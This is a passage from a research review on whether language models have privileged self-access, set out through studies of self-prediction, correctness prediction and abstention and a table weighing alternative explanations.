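Tests for privileged access check whether language models have something like Hampton's private signals. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with such access should judge its own state better than another model that has the same outside information. For example, one can ask a model how random its sampling setting was when it wrote a sentence. If another model can judge this equally well from the text, the first model may also be relying only on the text.

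Binder and colleagues (2024) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model did when both were trained on the same records of that behaviour. The advantage appeared mostly on simple tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) applied the same test to predictions about how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour and found no such advantage in Qwen3-8B or Llama 3.1 8B.

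*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour more than explanations from unrelated models that had given the same answers, even when those models were stronger. But the same habits could produce both a model's explanation and its later answers, so the explanation could help predict those answers even if the model never observes its habits.

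Abstention raises the question of whether models have privileged information about which answers they will get right. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B to predict from a question alone whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were right 77.6 per cent of the time, while those of Qwen2.5 72B, trained to predict Llama's correctness in the same way, were right 78.2 per cent of the time. However, Llama answers about 78 per cent of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well. The near-tie is therefore only weak evidence that Llama has no privileged information.

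*Masked by Consensus* offers a more sensitive comparison. Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either that model's internal activity or another model's. Across all questions, the model's own activity gave no advantage. But the models succeeded and failed together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so one model's activity was a good substitute for another's. On the factual questions where the models differed, classifiers using the model's own activity did about 5 per cent better, though they had no such advantage in mathematics.

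A classifier that uses another model's activity may do badly on these questions because it detects whether that other model knows the answer. That would require the other model's activity to contain information about its own knowledge, so the result still suggests that such information is partly specific to each model. The result doesn't show that the models use this information to decide whether to abstain.

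### Which explanations remain

The table sets out how far the experiments on abstaining and delegating exclude each explanation.

| Explanation in animals | Counterpart in models | How far the evidence excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cues | The question's wording or topic | The measured cues are not enough for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, or for many of the newer models in the Delegate Game. Other cues remain possible. |
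| Response competition | Competition between answers and abstaining | Competition in the output is not enough for the models that succeeded when they only had to choose between answering and delegating. It remains possible for the four models above. |
| Memory strength | An internal confidence signal | Not excluded. It fits the results for the four models above and for most models whose entropy Ackerman could measure. |
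| The animal's own hesitation | Text the model has already written | Excluded in the abstention experiment for GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen, which could write only a few characters. DeepSeek wrote longer responses. |

An internal confidence signal is therefore the best-supported explanation for at least part of the models' behaviour, but the signal may work through competition between responses rather than be an alternative to it. As in monkeys, the signal could also be about the possible answers rather than the model's own knowledge.

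The results of these experiments may not apply to newer models. The abstention experiment also left out extended reasoning, which can let a model use signs of doubt in its own text before it answers.
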